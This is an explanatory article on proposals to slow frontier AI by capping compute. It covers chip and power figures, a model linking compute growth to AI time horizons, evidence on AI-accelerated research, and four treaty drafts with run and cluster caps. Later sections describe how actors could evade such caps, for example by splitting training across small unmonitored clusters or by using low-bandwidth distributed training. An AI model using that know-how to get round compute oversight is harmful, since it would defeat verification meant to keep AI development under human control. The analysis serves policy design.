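# Proposals to slow frontier AI by restraining compute buildouts

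## What is being limited when a proposal limits AI compute?

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, currently large language models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Building and running these models takes enormous numbers of specialized chips, and the largest data centers draw as much power as a city. Researchers, legislators and some company leaders have proposed to slow frontier AI by restraining the supply of this processing power, known as compute. Some want an international treaty to cap the size of chip clusters or training runs. Others would stop data center construction, tax chips or AI output, restrict lending to data center builders, or have the companies agree among themselves to limit their compute.

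These proposals all limit "compute", but the word refers to several quantities, and a rule that limits one may still allow the others to grow.

### Units and a worked conversion

Compute can mean the hardware or the amount of calculation it performs. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, likens an amount of calculation to the distance a car travels. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The size of a training run is therefore measured in FLOP, while the capacity of a cluster (a set of chips networked closely enough to work on one job) is measured in FLOP/s. Treaty drafts use both units, and their names are easy to confuse.

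Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most common for AI in 2023 and 2024. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, where each number takes up 16 binary digits, and is about twice as fast at 8-bit precision. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that compiles public figures on AI hardware, uses 8-bit speeds and counts one Google TPUv7 chip as about 2.3 H100s. The choice of precision rarely matters when comparing chips, but it would matter a lot for a legal limit in FLOP/s. The drafters might not specify the precision, and the same cluster could then count as either 10^19 or 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

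The two kinds of quantity are related as follows:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each × utilization × time

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that a job achieves in practice, given that chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. Take 50% as a round figure, and take 10^26 FLOP as the size of the run, which is where Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts recent frontier training. With 10,000 H100-equivalents:

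- Peak speed: 10,000 × 10^15 = 10^19 FLOP/s
- Speed at 50% utilization: 5 × 10^18 FLOP/s
- Time needed: 10^26 ÷ (5 × 10^18) = 2 × 10^7 seconds, or about 231 days

The same run takes about 23 days with 100,000 H100-equivalents. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the smaller cluster's power draw at about 10 MW, or roughly a kilowatt for each chip and its supporting equipment.

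Power capacity is only a rough guide to compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists a site with Google chips at Lake Mariner that has 293,000 H100-equivalents on 210 MW, and a Huawei site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, that has 81,000 on 170 MW. Each megawatt supports almost three times as much compute at Lake Mariner as at Horinger. A limit in megawatts would favor whoever has more efficient chips, and it would allow more compute as chips improved.

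### Training, experiments and inference

Training is the process of adjusting a model's internal numbers until it performs well. It starts with a long run over a vast body of text, followed by further rounds such as reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. Training compute here covers all of these stages. Published estimates often count only the initial run, whereas the EU's AI Act counts all compute used to enhance the model before release, including compute used to generate artificial training data. Whether a model exceeds a limit can therefore depend on which definition is used.

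Experimental compute is the compute researchers use to test ideas before and between large training runs. Ostrovsky shows that final training runs used less than a quarter of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, abandoned approaches and unreleased models.

Inference means running a finished model to get output from it, for customers or the company's own staff. One chatbot answer takes roughly 10^14 FLOP, a trillionth of a frontier training run. But ChatGPT has around a billion users, and a thousand answers for each of them would take as much compute as the training run. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If final training runs took under a quarter of the research half that year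 as well, a cap on the final run would directly limit less than about an eighth of the company's compute.

### The present buildout

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier. Installation lags behind sales, so fewer were in operation, perhaps 12 to 16 million.

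The largest site that Epoch AI tracks is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. It holds about 1.475 million H100-equivalents and draws 1,246 MW. If every chip there worked on one job at 50% utilization, the site would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 38 hours, though operators usually divide a site among many jobs. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, holds about a million H100-equivalents. An Amazon site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has cost about $39 billion so far. Since August 2024, the record for compute at one site has doubled every seven months. The record for power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Compute has grown faster than power because chips have improved. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that Microsoft's Fairwater site in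 Wisconsin will reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. The companies forecast $720–740 billion for the full year. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI. US investment in data centers, computing hardware and networking was 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 0.7% before the boom.

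Most companies that develop frontier models do not own the chips they use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the largest hyperscalers (companies that run very large cloud data centers), owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI's median estimates of the compute each developer was using in December 2025 are 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges are wide (DeepMind's is 1.0 to 2.5 million), but together the five probably used less than half of the compute operating at the time. The rest served smaller developers, recommendation systems for advertising and social media feeds, image generation, biology and other uses. A limit on chips or buildings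 would restrict all these other uses too, whereas a limit on frontier training would mostly not affect them.

### Why reformers choose compute

A government that wanted to slow AI would find chips easier to restrict than other inputs, because chips are physical objects and come from few suppliers. It could in principle also restrict data, algorithms or researchers, but data and algorithms are easy to copy, and researchers can change employers or countries.

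The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from a panel of independent scientists, gives the standard case for regulating AI through compute. Frontier AI requires compute, and large stocks of it are hard to hide because they need big buildings and a lot of power. Inspectors can count the hardware, and whoever controls it can deny it to others. Few companies have large amounts of it, and a single manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that developers can estimate training compute before a run begins, so a rule can apply before the model exists, and that a high threshold leaves universities and small firms unaffected.

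The claim that outsiders can count compute has held up fairly well in practice. Working from satellite images, permits and company documents, with no power to demand anything, Epoch AI had located an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute by September 2026. (Finding a site that somebody wants to hide is a harder problem.)

Frontier AI requires a large amount of compute today, but better methods keep reducing the amount needed for any given capability, so the claim that compute is necessary supports limits less than it may seem to. Partly for this reason, the law journal article recommended using a compute threshold as a filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, not as an end in itself. The UN board likewise argued for compute as something to verify. Proposals for a slowdown borrow these arguments but also claim that less compute would mean slower gains in capability. That claim needs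 separate evidence.

Reformers hope to gain time for safety research, since methods for aligning and monitoring AI systems remain imperfect while the systems grow more capable. They also hope to give institutions time to act. If a legislature takes two years to pass a law, and compute at the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, the largest site will have about ten times as much compute when the law takes effect as when drafting began. Rival governments also need time to negotiate. The UN board expects that sophisticated on-chip verification would take a few years to develop and install on enough of the world's chips, and at the 2025 growth rate, the total computing power of those chips triples each year.

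However, a delay would postpone benefits along with risks, because the same chips serve a billion people and support work in medicine and science. It would also achieve little if nobody used the time for the research or talks that were supposed to justify it.

### Where each instrument acts

Between the chip factory and the finished model there are several places where a rule could apply.

| Where the rule acts | Typical rule | What it counts | Who must comply |
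|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production | Quota on output | Chips per year | Chipmakers |
| Siting and power | Moratorium or license for data centers | Sites or megawatts | Data center developers |
| Finance | Limit on loans for AI infrastructure | Dollars lent | Banks and other lenders |
| Price | Tax on compute, or on tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) | Chips, FLOP or tokens | Chip owners or AI companies |
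| Cluster size | Cap on chips in one network | FLOP/s | Cluster operators |
| Single training runs | Cap on the compute behind one model | FLOP | Developers |
| Division between uses | Ceiling on the share for research and training | Percentage of compute | Developers and cloud companies |

An agreement among companies could take almost any of these forms. It differs in who makes the rule, not in what the rule limits.

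Rules on production, siting, finance and cluster size restrict capacity, meaning how much hardware exists or how much of it can work together. Rules on training runs and on how compute is divided restrict use and leave the hardware in place. A tax can restrict either, depending on whether it falls on owning chips or on running them. Capacity is easier to check from outside, but a limit on total capacity affects a hospital's image classifier as well as the next frontier model. Limits on use can be much more precise, but enforcing them requires knowing what the chips are being used for.

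Limiting only training runs or only clusters leaves a gap. If a rule banned training runs above 10^26 FLOP but didn't limit clusters, a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete nearly sixteen runs of exactly that size in a year and learn from each. A developer limited to a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, with no cap on run size, could still reach 10^26 FLOP in under eight months, or 10^27 in a little over six years. Two of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare close both gaps by banning runs above 10^27 FLOP and separately capping cluster speed.

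Proposals also differ in whether they fix a level or slow a rate of growth. "Freezing the buildout" could mean holding annual spending on chips constant, holding the amount of compute shipped each year constant, or banning any additional chips. By the end of 2025, 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold. Two more years of tripling would bring the total to 180 million. If buyers instead spent the same amount each year as in 2025, the total would still reach about 60 million, because a dollar buys roughly 30% more compute each year. If chipmakers shipped only as much compute each year as they did in 2025, it would reach about 47 million. Only a ban on adding chips would keep it at 20 million. These totals ignore chips that wear out.

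Even under a complete ban on new chips, the leading developers could keep adding compute for a while. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In principle, they could still grow at least fivefold by outbidding everyone else for existing chips. OpenAI has been quadrupling its compute every year, and at that pace fivefold growth would take a little over a year.

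## Does slower growth in compute mean slower AI progress?

Compute and AI capability have risen together for years, but research staff and investment have grown too, so the correlation alone doesn't show how much progress would slow if only compute growth slowed. In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of capability. Evidence from 2026 suggests the real effect is large but probably less than proportional, because AI systems now do part of the research.

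### Capability measured in hours

The model measures capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model six times on every task, fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

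A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, and the model usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person would. Its chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

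The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and this steady trend makes it convenient for modeling. The tasks used to measure it are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can grade. METR warns that real jobs are messier and that horizons in other fields could differ by orders of magnitude. Conclusions drawn from horizons therefore apply most directly to technical work with checkable answers.

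### From compute growth to capability growth

Whitfill and colleagues work with four quantities:

- Y is the time horizon at 50% reliability.
- C is training compute.
- E is experimental compute.
- A is a multiplier for algorithmic progress. If A doubles, a training run gives the results that previously took a run twice the size.

Two equations connect them:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ, with λ and β both positive

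In the first equation, the horizon is some function F of "effective compute", A times C. The second equation, a standard economic model of research, gives the speed at which algorithms improve. The exponent λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

Dividing the second equation by A turns it into a percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

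Suppose experimental compute grows steadily. If A grew too fast, the bottom of the fraction would outpace the top and the growth of A would slow down. If A grew too slowly, its growth would speed up. It settles where top and bottom grow equally fast, which gives

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Whitfill and colleagues calculate that, with compute growing as fast as it has, A's growth gets halfway to this rate within months, so they ignore the transition.

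That leaves F. Both the horizon and R&D compute (training plus experiments) have grown exponentially at steady rates. Within the model, this is possible only if F is a power law, meaning that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. With γ as the exponent:

growth rate of Y = γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A)

If developers also keep a constant split between training and experiments, C and E grow at the same rate, g, and

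growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Everything in front of g is constant, so the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore doubles the time the horizon takes to double. If R&D compute doubled every year rather than quadrupling, the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, so growth in experiment compute contributes nearly as much as growth in training compute. A rule that stopped training runs from growing but didn't limit experiments would remove only about half of the horizon's growth.

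### What the test covers

To check the power law, Whitfill and colleagues needed models with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. They used two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes trained in nearly the same way. If F is a power law, a plot of log horizon against log training compute should be a straight line with the same slope for both families.

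They inferred most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They also ran Llama on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. Across 30 data points, a single shared slope gave an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the largest had less data relative to their size. Adjusting for how efficiently each run used its compute raised the R² to 0.949.

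This is decent evidence about F over four orders of magnitude of compute, though it comes from only two families, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive. It doesn't bear on the second equation, because the test holds algorithms fixed. The claim that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress is still an assumption. The historical trends can't confirm it, because research staff also grew exponentially over the period, and a model with researchers as the bottleneck could fit the same trends.

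The power law may be less regular than it looks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, while difficulty climbs steadily outside that range. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the historical growth in horizons may have come from crossing this easier range.

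The model also assumes that A multiplies compute equally well at every scale. The similar slopes for Llama and Qwen are consistent with this, but some methods help large models more than small ones. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, has an advantage over older recurrent networks that grows with scale. If many improvements are like that, a limit on training compute would also shrink the benefit of new algorithms and slow progress more than the model implies. If researchers can find most improvements in small experiments and then apply them to large runs, a limit would have less effect. A company can also adopt methods that rivals discovered with more compute, as Chinese developers under US export controls do, so a limit on one company would probably slow it less than the same limit on all of them.

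### OpenAI's plans as a natural slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030, which the news site *The Information* reported in September 2025. In those forecasts, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that growth after 2030 would stay at the rate forecast from 2029 to 2030. The slowdown comes from one company's spending plans, and the calculation doesn't model any policy.

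With slower compute growth, AI reaches one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after growth has slowed. A policy that slows compute growth would therefore do little to delay a capability that developers are about to reach, and much more to delay one that is several doublings away.

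The fall-off among the largest models may mean that each doubling of compute improves capability slightly less than the one before. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay before models can complete one-week tasks at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven. The delay grows because reaching the same capability takes more compute, so a shortage of compute holds progress back for longer.

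The slowdown that OpenAI's plans implied has not begun. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, an August 2026 Epoch AI article on Anthropic's buildout, concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further compute growth at the frontier.

### What a freeze would do

Some proposals would hold compute at a fixed level, which is much stricter than slowing its growth. To see the effect in the model, set E constant in the second equation and multiply both sides by βA^(β−1). The result is

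d(A^β)/dt = a constant

So A^β grows linearly. If β is 1, algorithms improve by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage. Progress never stops, but it is no longer exponential, because the percentage gain shrinks every year.

The paper's estimates can be used to calculate roughly how large the effect would be. Whitfill and colleagues estimate past algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year and γ at about 0.454. They do not estimate β separately, so the table uses two values. It shows the factor by which the horizon would have grown since a freeze on both training and experimental compute began.

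| Years since freeze | Compute keeps growing | Frozen, β = 1 | Frozen, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 11 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 116 | 2.3 | 3.1 |

After four years, the horizon would be two or three times its starting length under a freeze, and more than a hundred times its starting length without one. The 3.5-fold figure is uncertain (the 95% interval is about 2-fold to 37-fold), but if the model holds, a freeze would drastically slow the horizon's growth anywhere in that range.

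These figures describe a freeze on the compute a developer uses for R&D, which a ban on new chips would not immediately cause. A limit on spending would also be looser than a freeze, because a company whose annual spending on R&D compute stayed flat would still see its compute grow about 1.3-fold a year as chips improved. OpenAI's horizon and R&D compute have so far grown at nearly the same rate, so the horizon would eventually double about every two and a half years.

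### When AI does the research

All of this assumes that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. Researchers obviously matter too, and in an appendix Whitfill and colleagues add them, replacing E in the second equation with

E^(1−α) L^α

where L is research labor and α is its weight. Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas. It lets extra labor make up for scarce compute, though with diminishing returns. Using an estimate of 0.67 for α at OpenAI, and staff growth of 1.6-fold a year, they find that halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Under a complete freeze the difference is bigger in kind, because a growing staff keeps algorithmic progress exponential. On the same figures it would settle at about 1.35-fold a year, well below the historical 3.5-fold.

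Human staff can't grow much faster than that, but AI labor can. If AI systems do the research, better algorithms could let the same chips run more and better AI researchers, who would then find still better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues call this a software-only singularity. They assume in their main model that it doesn't happen, and they say the model would stop being accurate once one began.

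Their labor equation shows what such an acceleration would take. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of A doubled the research labor those chips could supply, the OpenAI estimates imply that progress would still slow over time. Ideas would get harder to find faster than the extra labor could compensate. For progress to speed up, each doubling of A would have to roughly triple the effective labor. That is conceivable, since better algorithms can make AI researchers smarter and reduce the compute each one needs. But the calculation favors acceleration by assuming that labor can replace compute without limit. If every promising idea needs some minimum amount of compute to test, a large AI workforce would spend most of its time waiting for chips.

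The best real-world evidence on this question comes from Anthropic, where a METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing internal data on models, compute and staffing and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thought other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

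The estimate is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check whether AI caused the acceleration.

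Even if the doubling is right, it took a much larger gain in labor to produce it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast for capability to improve twice as fast, because capability also depends on training compute. Algorithmic progress in turn depends on both labor and experimental compute. If the two matter equally, researchers would need to be four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. (Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.) Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that a fourfold speedup in labor would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast.

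So compute limits how much AI researchers can speed up progress, but they still speed it up. Compute may also explain some of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but R&D compute is a different quantity. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45. If Anthropic scaled up R&D compute in step with labor, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to under half, and limits on R&D compute look more effective.

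Tadepalli infers this scale-up from incentives, without measurements, and it was probably incomplete. Anthropic's total spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, so matching anything like a tenfold gain in labor within a year would have meant taking a lot of chips away from customers. Still, some scale-up seems likely, and 80% is probably too high for AI alone.

AI labor also requires chips. By Anthropic's own measure, its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D work (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). AI-driven R&D used about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute in one week of July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Under a tight limit on compute, running AI researchers leaves fewer chips for testing their ideas.

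METR observed no bottlenecks at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But Anthropic's compute was growing rapidly, so the absence of a bottleneck there is weak evidence about a company whose compute is frozen. AI also remains poor at some of the judgment that research requires. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Until that changes, people will still choose much of what to work on, and research labor won't grow as fast as the number of AI agents.

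### Did compute growth speed up as much as progress?

The paper relies on a seven-month doubling time that is out of date. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or 4.3 months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If that pace continues, models will reach one-month tasks (about 167 working hours) at 50% reliability in the second half of 2027. Whitfill and colleagues forecast this for 2029, even assuming no slowdown.

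Measurement problems probably don't explain the acceleration. Estimates of individual models' horizons are noisy. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* cited an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The trend across models is more reliable. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The easy stretch that Fithian found can't explain the recent pace either, because frontier models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025. But the acceleration may be narrow. Epoch AI found it on three of four metrics, and those three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models against automatically checked answers.

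In the model, only faster growth in compute can explain faster progress. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year, and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold. OpenAI's R&D compute used to grow at nearly the same rate as its horizon, so R&D compute at the frontier should now be growing about tenfold a year.

The available figures are well short of that. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* shows that the amount chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023. Spending has grown fastest at the leading developers. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, also by You, puts OpenAI's growth at threefold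 a year and Anthropic's at fourfold, with Anthropic's spending reaching nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Because a dollar buys 30% more compute each year, OpenAI's compute is growing roughly fourfold a year and Anthropic's roughly fivefold.

A company could have increased its R&D compute faster than its total by shifting chips from customers to R&D, but not for long. OpenAI already had about half of its compute in R&D, so it could double that share only once. A similar shift may have occurred inside training. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 because developers have been scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base, and can't keep doing so once it takes up a sizable fraction of their compute. As of November 2026, the slowdown hadn't appeared.

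FLOP/s may also understate how much more useful the hardware has become. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Reinforcement learning and AI-run research both consist largely of running agents. If Anthropic's chips improved in the same way, its fivefold growth in raw computing capacity would mean about ninefold growth in capacity for that kind of work, which is close to what the model requires. This is a best case for the model because it counts all R&D as running agents and compares a new measure of hardware with a historical trend in plain FLOP.

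Compute growth therefore probably did not speed up as much as progress did, and something else, most likely AI labor, supplied part of the difference. If compute still drives enough progress for a seven-month doubling time and the rest doesn't depend on compute, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about a quarter, lengthening the doubling time from 3.6 months to about 4.8. If the model is right and compute drives all progress, the doubling time would go to 7.2 months. The true figure is likely somewhere in between, since AIs doing research need chips both to run and to test their ideas.

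## What would a hard cap on clusters and training runs forbid?

If compute still drives much of AI progress, the most direct way to slow that progress is to ban training runs above a certain size. Four proposals set specific limits, which differ by a factor of a thousand. The strictest would ban runs that cost more than about a million dollars. The loosest would have allowed every run that any company had completed by the time the proposal was published.

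### The four proposals

The lowest cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at every kind of mental work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It would also ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP, which includes any further training of models that predate the treaty. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit the code, the data and a compute estimate in advance and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Runs below 10^22 FLOP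 would need no permission.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" for large training runs. It gives 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling, but says crossing it would trigger closer scrutiny, so it isn't clear that the paper proposes a ban at exactly that figure. A later comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten lists it as a strict cap.

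*A Narrow Path* is a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. Miotti (2023) had already put its central idea into treaty form in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the plan would cap training runs at 10^27 FLOP and clusters at 10^19 FLOP/s. Below those caps, developers and data centers would need licenses. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from Miotti's organization, ControlAI, sets the licensing thresholds at 10^25 FLOP and 10^17 FLOP/s. It adds a third license for building applications on a licensed model. The regulator would grant this license automatically unless changes to the model made it significantly more capable.

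Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, also proposes capping training at 10^27 FLOP. He sets out his plan in *How to not build AGI* (2025), a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, and in the essay's *Appendixes*.

| Proposal | Bans training runs above | Bans speeds above | Approval, license or registration for runs above | Oversight of clusters above |
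|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | No ban | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s, for a cluster | 10^25 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s, for running a model | 10^25 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) |

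Koopmanschap and Barten put the two speed limits in the same row of their comparison, but the limits restrict different things. Aguirre's caps how fast an AI system can compute its outputs. It would forbid running a model on more than about 100,000 H100s, but it doesn't limit the size of the cluster that trains the model. For training clusters above 10^18 FLOP/s, he wants chips that need regular permission from a remote authority to keep working.

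Aguirre also counts training compute more broadly than Scher and colleagues do. His total includes the compute used to prepare the data and, if a developer trains a small model on a larger model's output, the compute used to train the larger model. It excludes trial models that people looked at and discarded, so a company could run as many experiments as it liked. None of the four proposals caps the total compute a company uses for experiments, although Scher and colleagues would ban much of the research those experiments serve.

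### Why a limit on runs needs a limit on clusters

Inspectors can enforce a cap on training runs only where they can see what the chips are doing. Elsewhere, the only obstacle to an illegal run is the time it would take. Scher and colleagues would therefore require owners to keep any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. A set of 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

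At 16-bit precision and 50% utilization, the largest unmonitored cluster is this fast:

16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s

- Time to reach 10^24 FLOP: 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years
- Time to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of the largest training runs of 2025: 6.25 × 10^10 seconds, or about 1,980 years

Scher and colleagues give two years for the 10^24 run because they assume 8-bit precision, which doubles the speed. Under their treaty, an 8-bit operation counts as a full FLOP, so a developer can't halve the official size of a run by lowering the precision. Aguirre doesn't specify how to count 8-bit operations. He equates 10^18 FLOP/s with either 1,000 H100s or 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, but a B200 is ten times as fast as an H100 only if one measures the two chips at different precisions.

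By the same calculation, the largest cluster that escapes oversight would take about 63 years at 16-bit precision to reach the cap under Aguirre's plan and about 630 years under *A Narrow Path*. It would take only four years under Scher and colleagues' plan, even though they would monitor much smaller clusters than either of the others, because their cap is a thousand times lower.

The margin is even smaller for post-training. Sixteen H100s could reach the 10^23 FLOP limit in 145 days, or 73 days at 8-bit precision. Someone with a downloaded model and half a million dollars of chips could therefore exceed the limit undetected within a few months. The cluster's limited memory would make this hard with the very largest models.

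Owners could also divide a job among several clusters. Ten clusters of 16 chips in ten buildings could together reach 10^24 FLOP in under five months. To prevent this, Scher and colleagues would count chips as one cluster if they share a building, have links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or are used together on a job. The last condition covers the ten buildings, but inspectors would have to find these small, scattered clusters and discover that they were being used together. Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt that limits on connections between chips will stay useful for long, citing work at Google DeepMind that cut the bandwidth needed for distributed training about a hundredfold.

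### Which models the caps would have barred

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which all four caps would allow. Scher and colleagues' treaty would have barred several good but not leading models of 2024 and 2025 that used slightly more compute than its limit, including DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10^24 FLOP), DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24), and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit.

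A cap of 10^25 FLOP would have allowed those three and barred GPT-4, which Epoch AI puts at about 2 × 10^25, and the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, at about 4 × 10^25. But compute tracks capability only loosely. The cap would have allowed gpt-oss-120B, a much better model than the original GPT-4, because OpenAI trained it with about a quarter of the compute.

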